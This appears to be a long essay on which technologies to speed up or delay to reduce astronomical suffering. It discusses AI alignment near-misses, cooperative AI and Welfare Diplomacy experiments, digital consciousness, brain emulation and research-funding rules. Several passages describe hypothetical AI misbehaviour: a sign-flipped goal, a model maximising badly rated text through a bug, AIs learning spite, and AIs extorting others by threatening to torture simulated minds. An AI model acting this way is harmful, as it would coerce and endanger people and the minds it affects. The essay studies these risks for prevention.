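Carl Shulman pointed out that a civilisation might use some of its resources to create as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering take the same amount of energy to produce, even slightly benevolent people could make the future contain more happiness than suffering. That would matter a lot to a classical utilitarian. But the same technology could produce suffering just as efficiently, for instance to extort someone who cares about suffering, and the happiness elsewhere wouldn't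 help the victims.

### When alignment almost succeeds

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. But an almost aligned AI pays close attention to how minds feel, so a small mistake could make it far more harmful than an indifferent one. If a program contains a full description of what people value and tries to maximise it, changing one plus sign to a minus would make the program try to minimise it instead. DiGiovanni mentions a real, low-stakes case in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug caused the model to learn to produce as much of it as possible.

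AI could also go wrong in subtler ways. An AI that learns values from human history might learn the wrong ones. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI with a mistaken idea of happiness might create as many minds as it could in a state of misery. Or its makers might tell it to give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy to use as they pleased. If one in a million of eight billion owners were a sadist, sadists would control 8,000 of these territories.

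Whether alignment research reduces suffering depends on how often it leads to near misses and how bad they are. In an invented example, an indifferent AI causes 100 units of suffering on average and an aligned one causes 10. Research makes an indifferent AI 10 percentage points less likely, an aligned one 8 points more likely and a near miss 2 points more likely. In expectation, this removes 10 units of suffering from indifferent AI and adds 0.8 from aligned AI, so the research helps if near misses add less than 9.2. That holds if the average near miss causes less than 460 units (9.2 ÷ 0.02), or 4.6 times as much as an indifferent AI. If the 10 points were split evenly between aligned AI and near misses, the limit would be 190 units.

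Rare disasters can easily push the average over the limit. If 99 near misses in 100 were no worse than indifference and the other caused 50,000 units, the average would be 599. By contrast, someone who considers every failure an equally bad existential catastrophe would welcome the research in all these cases, because it makes success more likely.

Alignment could also help a cruel ruler by giving him a powerful AI that did exactly what he wanted. Even an AI with ordinary human values might spread life through space because people value life, without making sure the lives were good. For these reasons DiGiovanni doubts that alignment research robustly reduces s-risks.

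Gloor is more favourable to alignment research. He writes about what he calls downside-focused views, which in practice give priority to preventing bad outcomes over creating good ones. He expects ordinary alignment research to be roughly neutral or slightly good by the standards of these views, and research that takes care to avoid the worst failures to be very good. Both writers therefore have reason to favour the parts of the field that deal with those failures.

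### Designs that exclude the worst outcomes

Althaus and Gloor thought the worst futures are easier to avoid than a utopia is to create. If they were right, it should also be easier to design an AI that avoids the worst futures than one that creates a utopia. Sotala and Gloor suggested giving an AI a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious aim that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the AI would have to switch at the right moment.

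An AI whose fallback goal was to reduce suffering would give rival AIs a reason to threaten to create suffering. A more neutral fallback goal would be to buy time for people to keep working on alignment.

Another proposal, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is never to give an AI a full description of human values. An AI built only to design better solar panels would design worse ones if someone reversed its goal by mistake. It has no description of what people most fear, so no simple error will make it pursue that. This also makes the AI harder to extort. However, it can't create a utopia or recognise every kind of suffering it ought to prevent. The method therefore suits early systems with limited jobs, such as preventing an arms race while people decide what to do next.

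Developers could also change how they train AI. If a contest rewards only the final ranking, a player can benefit from giving up one point to make a rival lose three. An AI trained in many such contests might learn to harm others even when doing so also harms itself. DiGiovanni compares this to the evolution of malevolence in humans, and adds that an AI trained on human writing might imitate our desire for revenge.

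Companies don't want to sell spiteful products, and they will probably fix faults that customers notice. But a safeguard against a very rare disaster doesn't improve a system's ordinary performance, so a company racing its competitors is tempted to skip it. A small group of suffering reducers could make the most difference by working on these neglected safeguards, and people trying to prevent extinction have little reason to object.

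### Bargaining without threats

Two AIs can each be perfectly aligned with their owners and still cause vast suffering if the owners want different things. One might threaten to torture simulated people because the other cares about them. Neither side wants the threat carried out, but it could be if the first AI misjudges how much the second will concede. Countries end up in wars for similar reasons. They hide their strength, can't trust each other's promises, and disagree about what is fair.

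Cooperative AI research aims to prevent such failures, and DiGiovanni considers it a more robust way to reduce s-risks than alignment research. One idea is to make promises conditional. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. As *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains, this problem disappears if one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does. People struggle to make such commitments believable, but computer programs might be able to by letting each other read their code.

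Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals as a way to deflect threats. An AI's owners might train it to dislike a harmless event, such as a certain screen turning green, as much as it dislikes the torture of simulated people. A blackmailer could then gain as much by threatening to turn the screen green. If the AI refused to give in, the blackmailer would turn the screen green and nobody would suffer. This works only if the blackmailer believes that the goal is genuine and finds the screen at least as easy to threaten as the people. The goal also shouldn't make the AI more willing to give in, since that would invite more threats.

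#### Can cooperative skill outpace coercive skill?

An AI that understands its opponent well can find a deal that suits them both or tell a more convincing lie, and one that can bind itself to a peace treaty can also bind itself to carry out a threat. In a talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin therefore called for "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". They wanted the field to concentrate on skills that reliably make people better off and avoid those that are just as useful for manipulation and coercion.

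Better cooperation can also harm outsiders. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives as examples companies that fix prices and criminals who use reputation systems to find trustworthy partners. It adds that cooperation often depends on coercion, because somebody has to punish cheaters.

*Cooperative AI*, a post about what confuses beginners in the field, accepts that these skills are dangerous but argues that other people are developing them anyway, so the field should study them as they emerge and work out how to encourage good uses and suppress bad ones. This resembles the excuse Bostrom noticed among scientists threatened with funding cuts. It is a good argument only if researchers in the field add little to the dangerous skills themselves.

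To find out, researchers need a way to measure both kinds of skill. Clifton and Martin presented early work on this, and Clifton later helped supervise a practical test. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territories called supply centres. In the standard game, the first player to capture 18 centres wins. One player's gain is always another's loss, so a good player needs to deceive and betray.

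The new version lasts a fixed number of years and has no winner. Each winter, players earn welfare points equal to their supply centres minus their military units. A country with five centres earns no points if it has five units and five points if it has no units. If countries with five centres each disarm completely in the first winter of a ten-year game and keep their centres, they finish with 50 points each, compared with 5 if they wait until the last winter.

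Disarming is risky because a neighbour may attack. Mukobi and colleagues proved that on a simplified board with at least six players, a plan for everyone to disarm together can be stable, meaning that no player gains by breaking it alone, provided the others are ready to rearm and punish anyone who does. The exception is a plan to disarm two years before the end, which may leave too little time for the punishment. Disarming earlier is better for everyone but requires more coordination.

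The researchers measured cooperation by multiplying the players' average yearly scores, which rewards balanced outcomes. For example, two players averaging 5 points each produce a cooperation score of 25, while players averaging 9 and 1 produce a score of 9. The researchers measured vulnerability by adding one or two exploiters to the game. They also used the number of stolen supply centres as a rough measure of the skills that undermine cooperation, and found fewer thefts than in standard Diplomacy.

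Most of the language models the researchers tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, scored high by disarming together when they played against copies of themselves, but they were easy to exploit. These models are old, and the researchers ran only five games per condition, but the result still shows why the two kinds of skill are hard to separate. The obvious way to make such a player less exploitable is to make it better at spotting lies and punishing attackers, which would also make it better at coercion.

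One could run each new generation of models through the same game and check whether their joint welfare rises faster than their success at exploiting others. But the two scores have no common unit, so a 10 percent rise in each wouldn't show that the benefits and dangers had grown equally. The game also gives players no way to threaten anyone with torture, so a model could do well in it and still make terrible threats elsewhere.

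People who want to prevent extinction have their own reason to support this work, since a war between powerful AIs could kill everyone.

### Artificial consciousness

One reason to delay artificial consciousness is that blackmailers can't threaten to torture simulated people if nobody knows how to create them. Another is that people might carelessly cause artificial minds to suffer. Tomasik thought this might already be happening on a very small scale. In a 2014 paper, he argued that programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards and punishments much as animals do, have a very small but nonzero moral importance.

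The risk from suffering programs depends partly on how simple a suffering mind can be. A US National Research Council committee concluded that at least all vertebrates can probably feel pain. Sotala and Gloor suggested that pain may have evolved because it is the simplest way to serve its function, in which case AI designers might arrive at it too. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested that suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, which is a system's representation of itself. If so, suffering programs would be rarer, but a builder might still create one without realising it.

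In 2021 Metzinger proposed a global moratorium, lasting until 2050, on research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Meanwhile, researchers would try to work out which kinds of conscious experience, if any, it would be acceptable to create. The ban could end early, continue or become more specific, depending on what they learned.

Caution about creating digital minds can be justified even if programs probably can't suffer. If a company ran ten billion copies of a program that had a 1 percent chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of sufferers would be 100 million. But digital minds might also be happy. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, and thinks a digital mind is as likely to have one as the other, has no reason to avoid creating digital minds.

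Even so, such a person could accept a temporary ban. By Bostrom's arithmetic, waiting from 2021 to 2050 would lose about 29 billionths of the future's value. A small improvement in how people treat digital minds would be worth much more than that. Existential-risk reducers would have reason to oppose the ban only if it made some other danger worse, for example by letting less careful developers take the lead in AI.

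Enforcement is the harder problem because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so inspectors couldn't tell which systems broke the rules. A ban on knowingly taking the risk would also reward ignorance, because a company that never asked whether its products were conscious could say it didn't know. Requiring companies to investigate would help, but they would still disagree about the evidence.

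A moratorium would probably work best against projects that openly try to build conscious machines. Few companies need their products to be conscious, so such a ban would cost them little. It would be least effective if consciousness arose by accident in a very profitable system, which may be the more likely way for conscious machines to appear in large numbers.

### Brain emulation

An emulation, meaning a working copy of a human brain, would probably be able to feel whatever the original person could feel, including fear, boredom and pain. Its capacity to suffer is therefore harder to doubt than that of most AI designs.

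An emulation could also run much faster than a human brain. At 100,000 times human speed, one of the speeds Bostrom imagined, an emulation left in distress for eight hours overnight would experience about 91 years of it. The first emulations might fare especially badly, because an imperfect scan could produce something like a person with severe brain damage who can't explain what is wrong.

If emulations became cheap, their welfare would depend heavily on the economy they worked in. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom again raised his worry that competition might favour unhappy minds, and asked readers to imagine running up a steep treadmill for almost half a century, with no break until death. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor objected that this depends on a lucky coincidence between what is profitable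 and what is pleasant. An employer who could copy any worker a million times might choose someone who loved the job or someone who worked harder out of fear.

There is also a case for wanting emulations before other digital minds. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. If red had started to look green along the way, the person would have failed to notice a dramatic change in their experience while thinking perfectly clearly, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that the experience stayed much the same.

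If this is right, we could look for suffering in an emulation using the same signs we use in humans. We have no such signs for an AI with an unfamiliar design. Someone who thinks digital minds are coming anyway might therefore prefer the kind whose pain we can recognise. But people might recognise the pain and still not relieve it. Technology coupling is a further problem, because brain research might lead to neuromorphic AI before it leads to emulation.

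On balance, suffering reducers have reason to delay emulation, at least until emulations have legal protection. Existential-risk reducers may disagree if they have little hope of controlling other kinds of AI, since an emulation would start out with human motives.

### Space settlement

Settling space would multiply whatever a civilisation already does, good or bad, and make mistakes harder to correct. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. If a distant colony began to mistreat digital minds, the news might take tens of thousands of years to reach Earth, and a reply would take just as long. DiGiovanni argues that such distances could severely limit coordination if people settled space before reflecting enough on their values.

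Settlers might also bring wildlife to other planets because they love nature. If they did nothing to protect the animals, each planet could repeat Earth's long history of predation, starvation and disease.

Staying on Earth also has risks. There may be billions of planets in the Milky Way that could support life, and some may have animals that suffer without anyone to help them. Less compassionate aliens might also settle the space we left empty. An empty-looking sky doesn't rule out either possibility, since telescopes wouldn't detect distant wild animals. But a civilisation that could relieve this suffering could also create much more of its own. DiGiovanni therefore thinks it is safer to make future people more willing to help, in case they go into space anyway, than to encourage them to go.

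He also warns that lobbying governments against space exploration might only cancel out other people's lobbying for it. A deal like Tomasik's, which traded space settlement for safety measures, could include a delay until the safeguards were in place. By Bostrom's arithmetic, waiting a thousand years would reduce the future's value by only a millionth, so people who hope for a vast civilisation could accept the delay.

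Existential-risk reducers may want a self-sufficient colony on Mars soon, as insurance against a disaster on Earth. For suffering reducers, it is a kind of disaster shelter, and the same objections apply. The two groups might agree to allow the colony and postpone expansion beyond the solar system, though the colonists might not feel bound by the agreement.

### Engineering suffering out of biology

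If life in space is inevitable, one might try to change what life feels like. The philosopher David Pearce has argued since the 1990s that biotechnology should be used to abolish suffering. He imagines creatures motivated by "gradients of bliss", because constant, uniform bliss would give them no reason to do one thing rather than another. Touching a hot stove, for example, would make them feel less wonderful but never bad, and they would still pull their hands away.

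For people who worry mainly about astronomical suffering, the main doubt is whether this is urgent. DiGiovanni gives two reasons to think it isn't. First, if the future goes reasonably well, people will probably become richer, kinder and better at medicine, and remove many familiar causes of suffering without our help. Second, there is little suffering in the universe today compared with what an advanced civilisation could create.

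To illustrate the second reason, suppose that ending all suffering on Earth would prevent one unit of suffering, and that there is a 1 percent chance of a future with a million units. Cutting that chance to 0.9 percent would prevent 1,000 units in expectation. This doesn't make today's suffering unimportant. The example also assumes that someone knows how to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, whereas we have much better evidence about how to relieve pain now.

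The first reason is also open to question. People have long had the means to treat farm animals better, and have mostly used new technology to farm more of them. Qualia Computing's *the biointelligence explosion* (2016) expects computers to accelerate especially the rule-following, mathematical intelligence that IQ tests measure, which it describes as "mind-blind". It considers such intelligence necessary but not sufficient for phasing out the biology of suffering. If so, progress in AI won't end suffering unless people also come to care more about other minds.

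The best long-term argument for Pearce's project may concern digital minds. Sotala and Gloor mention his gradients of bliss as a possible way to design minds that never need to suffer. If researchers learned how an animal can avoid injury without pain, AI designers might be able to use the same method. A company indifferent to suffering would adopt it only if it was cheap, which is a reason to develop it early.

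People who learn how to reduce pain will probably also learn how to increase it. Sotala and Gloor note that future technology may allow states of mind worse than any our biology now permits. A torturer with that knowledge could do more harm than any in history. People who had never felt pain might also take it less seriously in others. So there is a good case for researching painless motivation, but a weaker one for making the whole project a priority. Existential-risk reducers would mostly be indifferent, unless the changes made people worse at noticing danger.

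### Consciousness research

Several of these judgements would be easier if we knew which systems can suffer. Inspectors could enforce a moratorium, companies could choose painless designs, and nobody would need to protect programs that feel nothing. For this reason, Sotala and Gloor recommended research on the biological and computational basis of suffering.

But a theory good enough to detect suffering in a machine might also explain how to build a machine that suffers. This is worse than the usual problem with dual-use research, because a blackmailer might need this knowledge to make a threat believable. Today, someone who threatens to torture a computer program can't prove that it would feel anything.

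Whether the research does more good than harm depends on whether future suffering is more likely to be accidental or deliberate. In a hypothetical case, the chance without the research is 4 percent for vast accidental suffering and 0.5 percent for vast deliberate suffering. If the research halves the first risk and doubles the second, the total falls from 4.5 to 3 percent. But this removes two percentage points of accidental risk and adds half a point of deliberate risk, so the research does more harm than good if deliberate suffering is usually more than four times as bad.

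The research also helps only if people act on it. Scientists already agree that pigs and chickens can suffer, but factory farms still operate. Knowledge would probably do more good if laws protected any mind shown to be capable of suffering.

Researchers could lower the risk by studying the signs of pain in humans and animals and looking for similar processes in existing AI systems, without trying to build anything new that suffers. This would also fit Metzinger's moratorium, which can't become more precise without better evidence. A sufficiently detailed list of the signs of suffering would start to resemble instructions for building a system that suffers, but we know so little for now that the benefit of better detection probably outweighs this risk.

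### The candidates compared

The confidence ratings in the table are rough judgements about the arguments above. They concern only the effect on astronomical suffering, and they assume that suffering reducers keep cooperating with people who have other goals.

| Technology | Preferred timing | Main reason | Confidence | Would existential-risk reducers choose differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI alignment | Speed up, with precautions | An indifferent AI might create vast numbers of suffering minds, but a near miss could be worse | Low to medium | **Partly.** They would speed it up with fewer reservations |
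| AI designs that exclude the worst outcomes | Speed up | They prevent terrible failures without requiring a perfect AI | Fairly high | No, though they might give it less priority |
| Bargaining methods for AI | Speed up those that don't also help coercion | Conflict and extortion could cause suffering that nobody wants | Medium | No, because AI wars could also cause extinction |
| Artificial consciousness | Delay | Nobody can yet tell which systems suffer or protect them | Fairly high for delay, low for enforcing it | **Possibly.** Some value happy digital minds, though a short delay costs them little |
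| Brain emulation | Delay until protections exist | Emulations could suffer as humans do, much faster and in far greater numbers | Low | **Possibly.** Some may prefer it to other routes to superintelligence |
| Settlement of other stars | Delay | It multiplies suffering and makes mistakes hard to correct | Medium | **Partly.** They may want colonies sooner as insurance |
| Genetic engineering against suffering | Speed up research on painless motivation, but give the rest lower priority | Future people may do the rest anyway, and the knowledge could be misused | Low to medium | **Yes.** Most would have no strong preference |
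| Consciousness research | Speed up detection and delay attempts to build conscious systems | Detection could prevent accidental suffering but might help people cause it deliberately | Low | **Partly.** They have less reason to make it a priority |

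## Turning the idea into a rule for research policy, 2015 to 2024

A funder with hundreds of grant applications can't work out the long-run effects of each one from scratch, so it needs a rule that other people can check for sorting research. Between 2015 and 2024, several writers tried to turn differential technological development into such a rule. They mostly focused on extinction and other global disasters, so someone worried about astronomical suffering can't adopt their proposals unchanged.

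### A funder does the sums

Open Philanthropy funded both scientific research and work on global catastrophes, so its science grants could hasten the dangers its other grants aimed to prevent. In *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*, one of its researchers began asking which fields it would be good or bad to speed up. The candidates included bioengineering, geoengineering, nanotechnology, neuroscience and robotics, but the researcher started with AI.

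Bostrom had already pointed out that faster AI development leaves less time to prepare for AI but also means fewer years exposed to other dangers that AI might remove. To put numbers on this trade-off, the researcher used the 2008 survey that Tomasik had used for pandemics. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 gives about 0.165 points a year. Getting AI a year sooner therefore lowers the total risk if the lost year of preparation adds less than 0.165 points to the risk from AI.

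In the researcher's example, 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 to 2.5 percent. Each lost year of research would then add 0.125 percentage points of risk, so speeding up AI would make extinction less likely. But if ten years of research were enough to halve the risk, each lost year would add 0.25 points, and speeding up would be a mistake. The break-even point is about 15 years, and nobody knew whether the true figure was higher or lower.

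The effect of getting AI sooner also depends on how dangerous AI is compared with all other threats, and on when those threats would arrive. If AI were as dangerous as all the others combined, raising its risk by just 1.2 percent of its initial value would cancel the benefit of getting it a year sooner. If AI would arrive in 2050 and dangerous nanotechnology in 2060, getting AI even sooner would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology. The researcher had little confidence in the survey's estimates and concluded only that the overall effect was unclear.

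The model includes only extinction risk. For someone trying to prevent astronomical suffering, avoiding a pandemic or war that kills everyone helps little, but the harm still counts in full if a less prepared world builds an AI that creates suffering minds. The figures that left Open Philanthropy undecided would therefore give that person a reason to slow AI down.

### A black ball in the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributed to luck rather than caution.

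Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if a nuclear bomb could have been made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Building one actually requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to explain the danger to his colleagues to persuade them not to publish, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method anyway.

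Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defined devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

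Bostrom repeated his principle of differential technological development and extended it to technologies that could devastate civilisation without ending it. He had to change his urn metaphor to fit the principle, because nobody can choose which ball to draw first if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise. He gave the balls textures, which offer some clue to their colour, and connected some of them with strings, so that pulling out one drags others along. The strings represent his idea of technology couplings. He also replaced the single hand in the urn with a crowd of scuffling prospectors.

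The likely effects of some technologies seemed clear enough to act on. He advised researchers not to work on biological weapons. He also advised against work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for making nuclear bombs easier to build. He wanted researchers to think twice before speeding up the development of machines that make DNA, and to speed up technologies that detect disease outbreaks or secret weapons programmes.

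Delay only postpones the danger if the defence never comes. In the example of easy bombs, there may be no affordable way to protect a city. Bostrom thought that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from such a weapon by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how powerful the weapon would be. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be one, or thousands. Halving the attackers lowers their number by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across three orders of magnitude, this removes about a tenth of the risk, and across six orders about a twentieth.

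Bostrom concluded that a general solution would require extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. He said almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considered well known. They may be reason enough for someone focused on reducing suffering to reject this solution. Bostrom himself had warned in 2002 that surveillance could make a bad world government permanent.

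The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed the strategy more briefly in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, emphasizing acceleration. He wrote that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that people may still be able to reduce existential risk by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

### From a principle to a procedure

Bostrom and Ord did not tell research agencies how to apply the idea. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg tried to make it usable for governments, charitable funders and companies. They were writing for people who work on responsible innovation, a field that tries to steer research towards socially good results. They thought the field had concentrated too much on one technology at a time and neglected how technologies affect each other.

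Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter partly based on the joint paper, defines the strategy in one line: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." Three kinds of technology can reduce the risk from another:

- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself. Carbon capture, for example, reduces the emissions of a coal plant.
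- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and protect people from it.
- Substitute technologies do the same job with less risk, as solar panels do for coal.

The boundaries between these groups are loose. Sandberg lists seat belts and crumple zones as defensive, though one could just as well say they change the car. This doesn't matter much in practice, because a funder who puts seat belts in the wrong group will still fund them.

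Put as a series of steps, the approach of Sandbrink and colleagues looks roughly like this:

1. Choose a specific risk.
2. List the technologies that increase it and those that could reduce it.
3. Ask whether anyone can foresee these effects well enough to act.
4. Ask whether anyone can change when the technologies arrive, for example through grants or regulation.
5. Weigh the resulting options against everything else that matters.

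In October 2022, the abstract of *Differential technology development* presented a "principle" that could still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. By December 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues had rewritten the abstract to describe one lens among others for generating options, not a substitute for broader governance, and had removed the claim about late action. By the time *Science and Public Policy* published the paper in July 2024, they were calling the approach "risk-sensitive innovation". The more modest claim was sensible, because following a rule based on only one risk can delay a medicine that would save millions of lives.

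For the third step, Sandberg suggests that foresight is most likely to work when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens. For example, people knew that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

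He also gives examples of failure. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it to design stealth bombers.

#### One case from start to finish

Biologists can order DNA online, so the specific risk in the first step is that a malicious customer could order parts of a dangerous virus.

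Cheaper DNA synthesis increases the risk, as do benchtop machines that let buyers make DNA in their own laboratories. Software that screens orders for dangerous sequences is a safety technology. Sandberg thinks it has to do more than compare orders with a list of known pathogens, presumably because a customer could order something dangerous that isn't on the list. Outbreak detection and faster vaccines are defensive technologies. Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies sell DNA synthesis as a service, as a substitute for benchtop machines.

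The danger is fairly easy to foresee because it comes from the technology's defining feature, which is making the sequence the customer asks for, and because the machines improve gradually.

For the fourth step, suppose that benchtop machines good enough to make a dangerous virus will go on sale in six years, and that reliable built-in screening will take ten. That leaves a four-year gap in which the machines could be sold without reliable screening. Research grants might bring the screening forward by two years, and a licensing rule could keep unscreened machines off the market for the other two. The rule could close the gap by itself, but the grants would make it easier to keep, because it would have to hold for two years instead of four against companies that want to sell their machines.

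The fifth step is to consider the drawbacks of screening. Screening makes DNA slower and more expensive to buy. Companies may not want an outsider to see their orders. A detailed list of dangerous sequences would also be useful to an attacker.

The main weakness is that the attacker can choose the supplier. If nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, the protection is much less than 90 percent, because the attacker will look for the tenth. So the licensing rule has to cover nearly every country that makes the machines.

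Someone trying to prevent astronomical suffering can apply Tomasik's test to the same case. By the survey's rough figures, preventing engineered pandemics passes the test if pandemics that leave survivors make the future more than 25 percent worse on average. It is plausible, but far from certain, that they do.

#### Putting a suffering risk into the procedure

The risk in the first step of the procedure does not have to be extinction. A funder could choose artificial suffering instead, and the second step would be fairly easy. For example, research on motivation without pain is a safety technology, and machines that work without consciousness are substitutes for conscious ones.

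The third step is the problem because, without a reliable test for suffering in software, nobody can track its growth as the technology spreads, whereas people can count the deaths from a virus. Sandberg adopts three conditions under which technical fixes tend to work. The fix should act directly on the cause, people should agree on how to judge the result, and researchers should be improving an existing technical core. A method for detecting pain in machines probably fails the second condition and perhaps the third. A safeguard against accidentally reversing an AI's goal does better on all three, since programmers can check whether it works without settling questions about consciousness. That is another reason to favour AI designs that exclude the worst outcomes.

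Sandberg also gives a general reason to prefer speeding up protective technologies to slowing down harmful ones, which is that a single funder can start a technology but stopping one requires everyone to refrain. Suppose ten laboratories could each build a harmful technology, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. This is the unilateralist's curse. The same effect helps protective technologies. If ten funders each have a 30 percent chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one funds it is about 97 percent.

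This works only if the project really is protective.

### Can anyone tell which technologies are protective?

Nielsen has put this question to many well-informed people. Oddly, they often deny that a technology is hard to classify, yet classify it in opposite ways. Some tell him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. He discusses five such cases.

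A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. This capability looks offensive because it means being able to destroy another country, but it also looks defensive because its purpose is to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons. Whether it should count as offensive or defensive may depend on how easily the country could use the same missiles to strike first, and on its military doctrine and relations with its neighbours.

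Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" missile shield would make nuclear war more likely, even though a shield only shoots down missiles. Suppose that a rival has 1,000 warheads and the shield stops 90 percent of those fired. If the rival attacks first with all of them, 100 get through. If the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 950 on the ground, the rival has only 50 left to fire back, and five get through. The shield therefore protects its owner much better if the owner attacks first. Knowing this, the rival may decide to attack before the owner does.

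Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with superintelligent machines, but they might also let a company, a government or a hacker influence what people think. Nielsen suspects that the outcome depends on choices that designers haven't made yet, such as who owns the device and how secure it is.

Vaccines are the hardest of the five to object to, and Nielsen considers them protective on balance. But an army that had vaccinated its own soldiers could release a disease, and a government could withhold a vaccine from people it wanted to harm.

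Nielsen's last case is geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate. Some people see it as protection against global warming, while others worry about side effects such as disruption of the Indian monsoon, which would threaten the food supply of a large part of the world. Nielsen cites Bostrom as thinking that geoengineering is obviously dangerous. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom warned only against forms that would let random individuals make drastic changes to the climate. Someone could oppose those forms and still support a method that only a large group of countries could use.

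These examples matter because funders are already supporting work under this heading. If they put a harmful technology in the protective category, the blessing turns back into the curse. With ten funders, each 10 percent likely to make the mistake, there is again a 65 percent chance that at least one funds it. Nielsen therefore wonders whether the category is defined well enough to be useful. He doesn't doubt this for current technologies like flame-retardant building materials or better aircraft engineering. But the strategy was supposed to guide long-term investment in new technologies, and he is tempted to respond to problems only when they are imminent or well understood instead.

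That alternative would leave suffering reducers with very little to do, since most of the technologies they worry about don't exist yet. They might also act too late, because there would be no time to respond once an AI had taken control.

The five cases are also not a fair sample of technology. Nielsen chose them because they are ambiguous, and two are about nuclear deterrence, where each side's safety depends on the other's fear. A funder who leaves out the ambiguous cases can still support outbreak detection or safer laboratories. But many candidates for preventing astronomical suffering are more like missile shields than flame-retardant materials. An AI that is very good at bargaining, for example, could prevent a war or use threats to win one.

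### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of everyday life and very hard to change. Bostrom cited Collingridge when he admitted that his own principle would be difficult to carry out. Sandberg draws the same lesson from the history of bans, since people have rarely heard of a technology that will affect them when they could do most about it.

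Early refrigerators, for example, used ammonia, which is poisonous. Manufacturers switched to CFCs, which seemed much safer, and Nielsen counts this as a case where the market reduced risk. CFCs were an excellent substitute technology by the standards of the time, but scientists later discovered that they were destroying the ozone layer, so they had to be replaced too.

Steering technology can still be worthwhile despite this dilemma. Suppose, as an invented example, that people who act early can change a technology's arrival by ten years but have only a 60 percent chance of choosing the right direction. If a right choice removes ten years of danger and a wrong one adds ten, they remove two years on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). People who act late might be right 95 percent of the time but able to change the arrival by only one year, so they remove 0.9 years on average. People who act in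 between, with an 80 percent chance of being right and five years of influence, remove three. The best time to act may therefore be before the evidence is conclusive. But if people have only a 50 percent chance of being right, they have no reason to act, because their average effect is zero however much influence they have.

#### Sorting uses instead of technologies

One reply to Nielsen is that the same technology can have good and bad uses, so funders should sort the uses. *Beyond Defensive Technology* discusses technologies that work only when someone is using them for defence. A funder of a brain-computer interface could insist that the user control the device and that nobody be able to send it commands from outside. The funder would then judge whether a particular design prevents a particular abuse, rather than whether the whole technology is good.

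This depends on people leaving the restrictions in place. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without a code. The armed forces resented the locks and took years to install them properly. According to Sandberg, the forces may even have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that designers should build safety in from the start, because people often use later additions poorly.

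#### Checking again, with outsiders

Nielsen advises re-evaluating projects regularly and getting independent evaluations from many kinds of people. In the Netherlands, the Rathenau Instituut's *Do not only apply precaution afterwards* suggests that funders can require a research programme to organise critical research against itself. The nanotechnology programme NanoNext did this. Outsiders are useful because official risk models can miss dangers that don't fit them. Regulators banned three neonicotinoid insecticides only after scientists and campaigners had shown that the earlier risk assessments were flawed.

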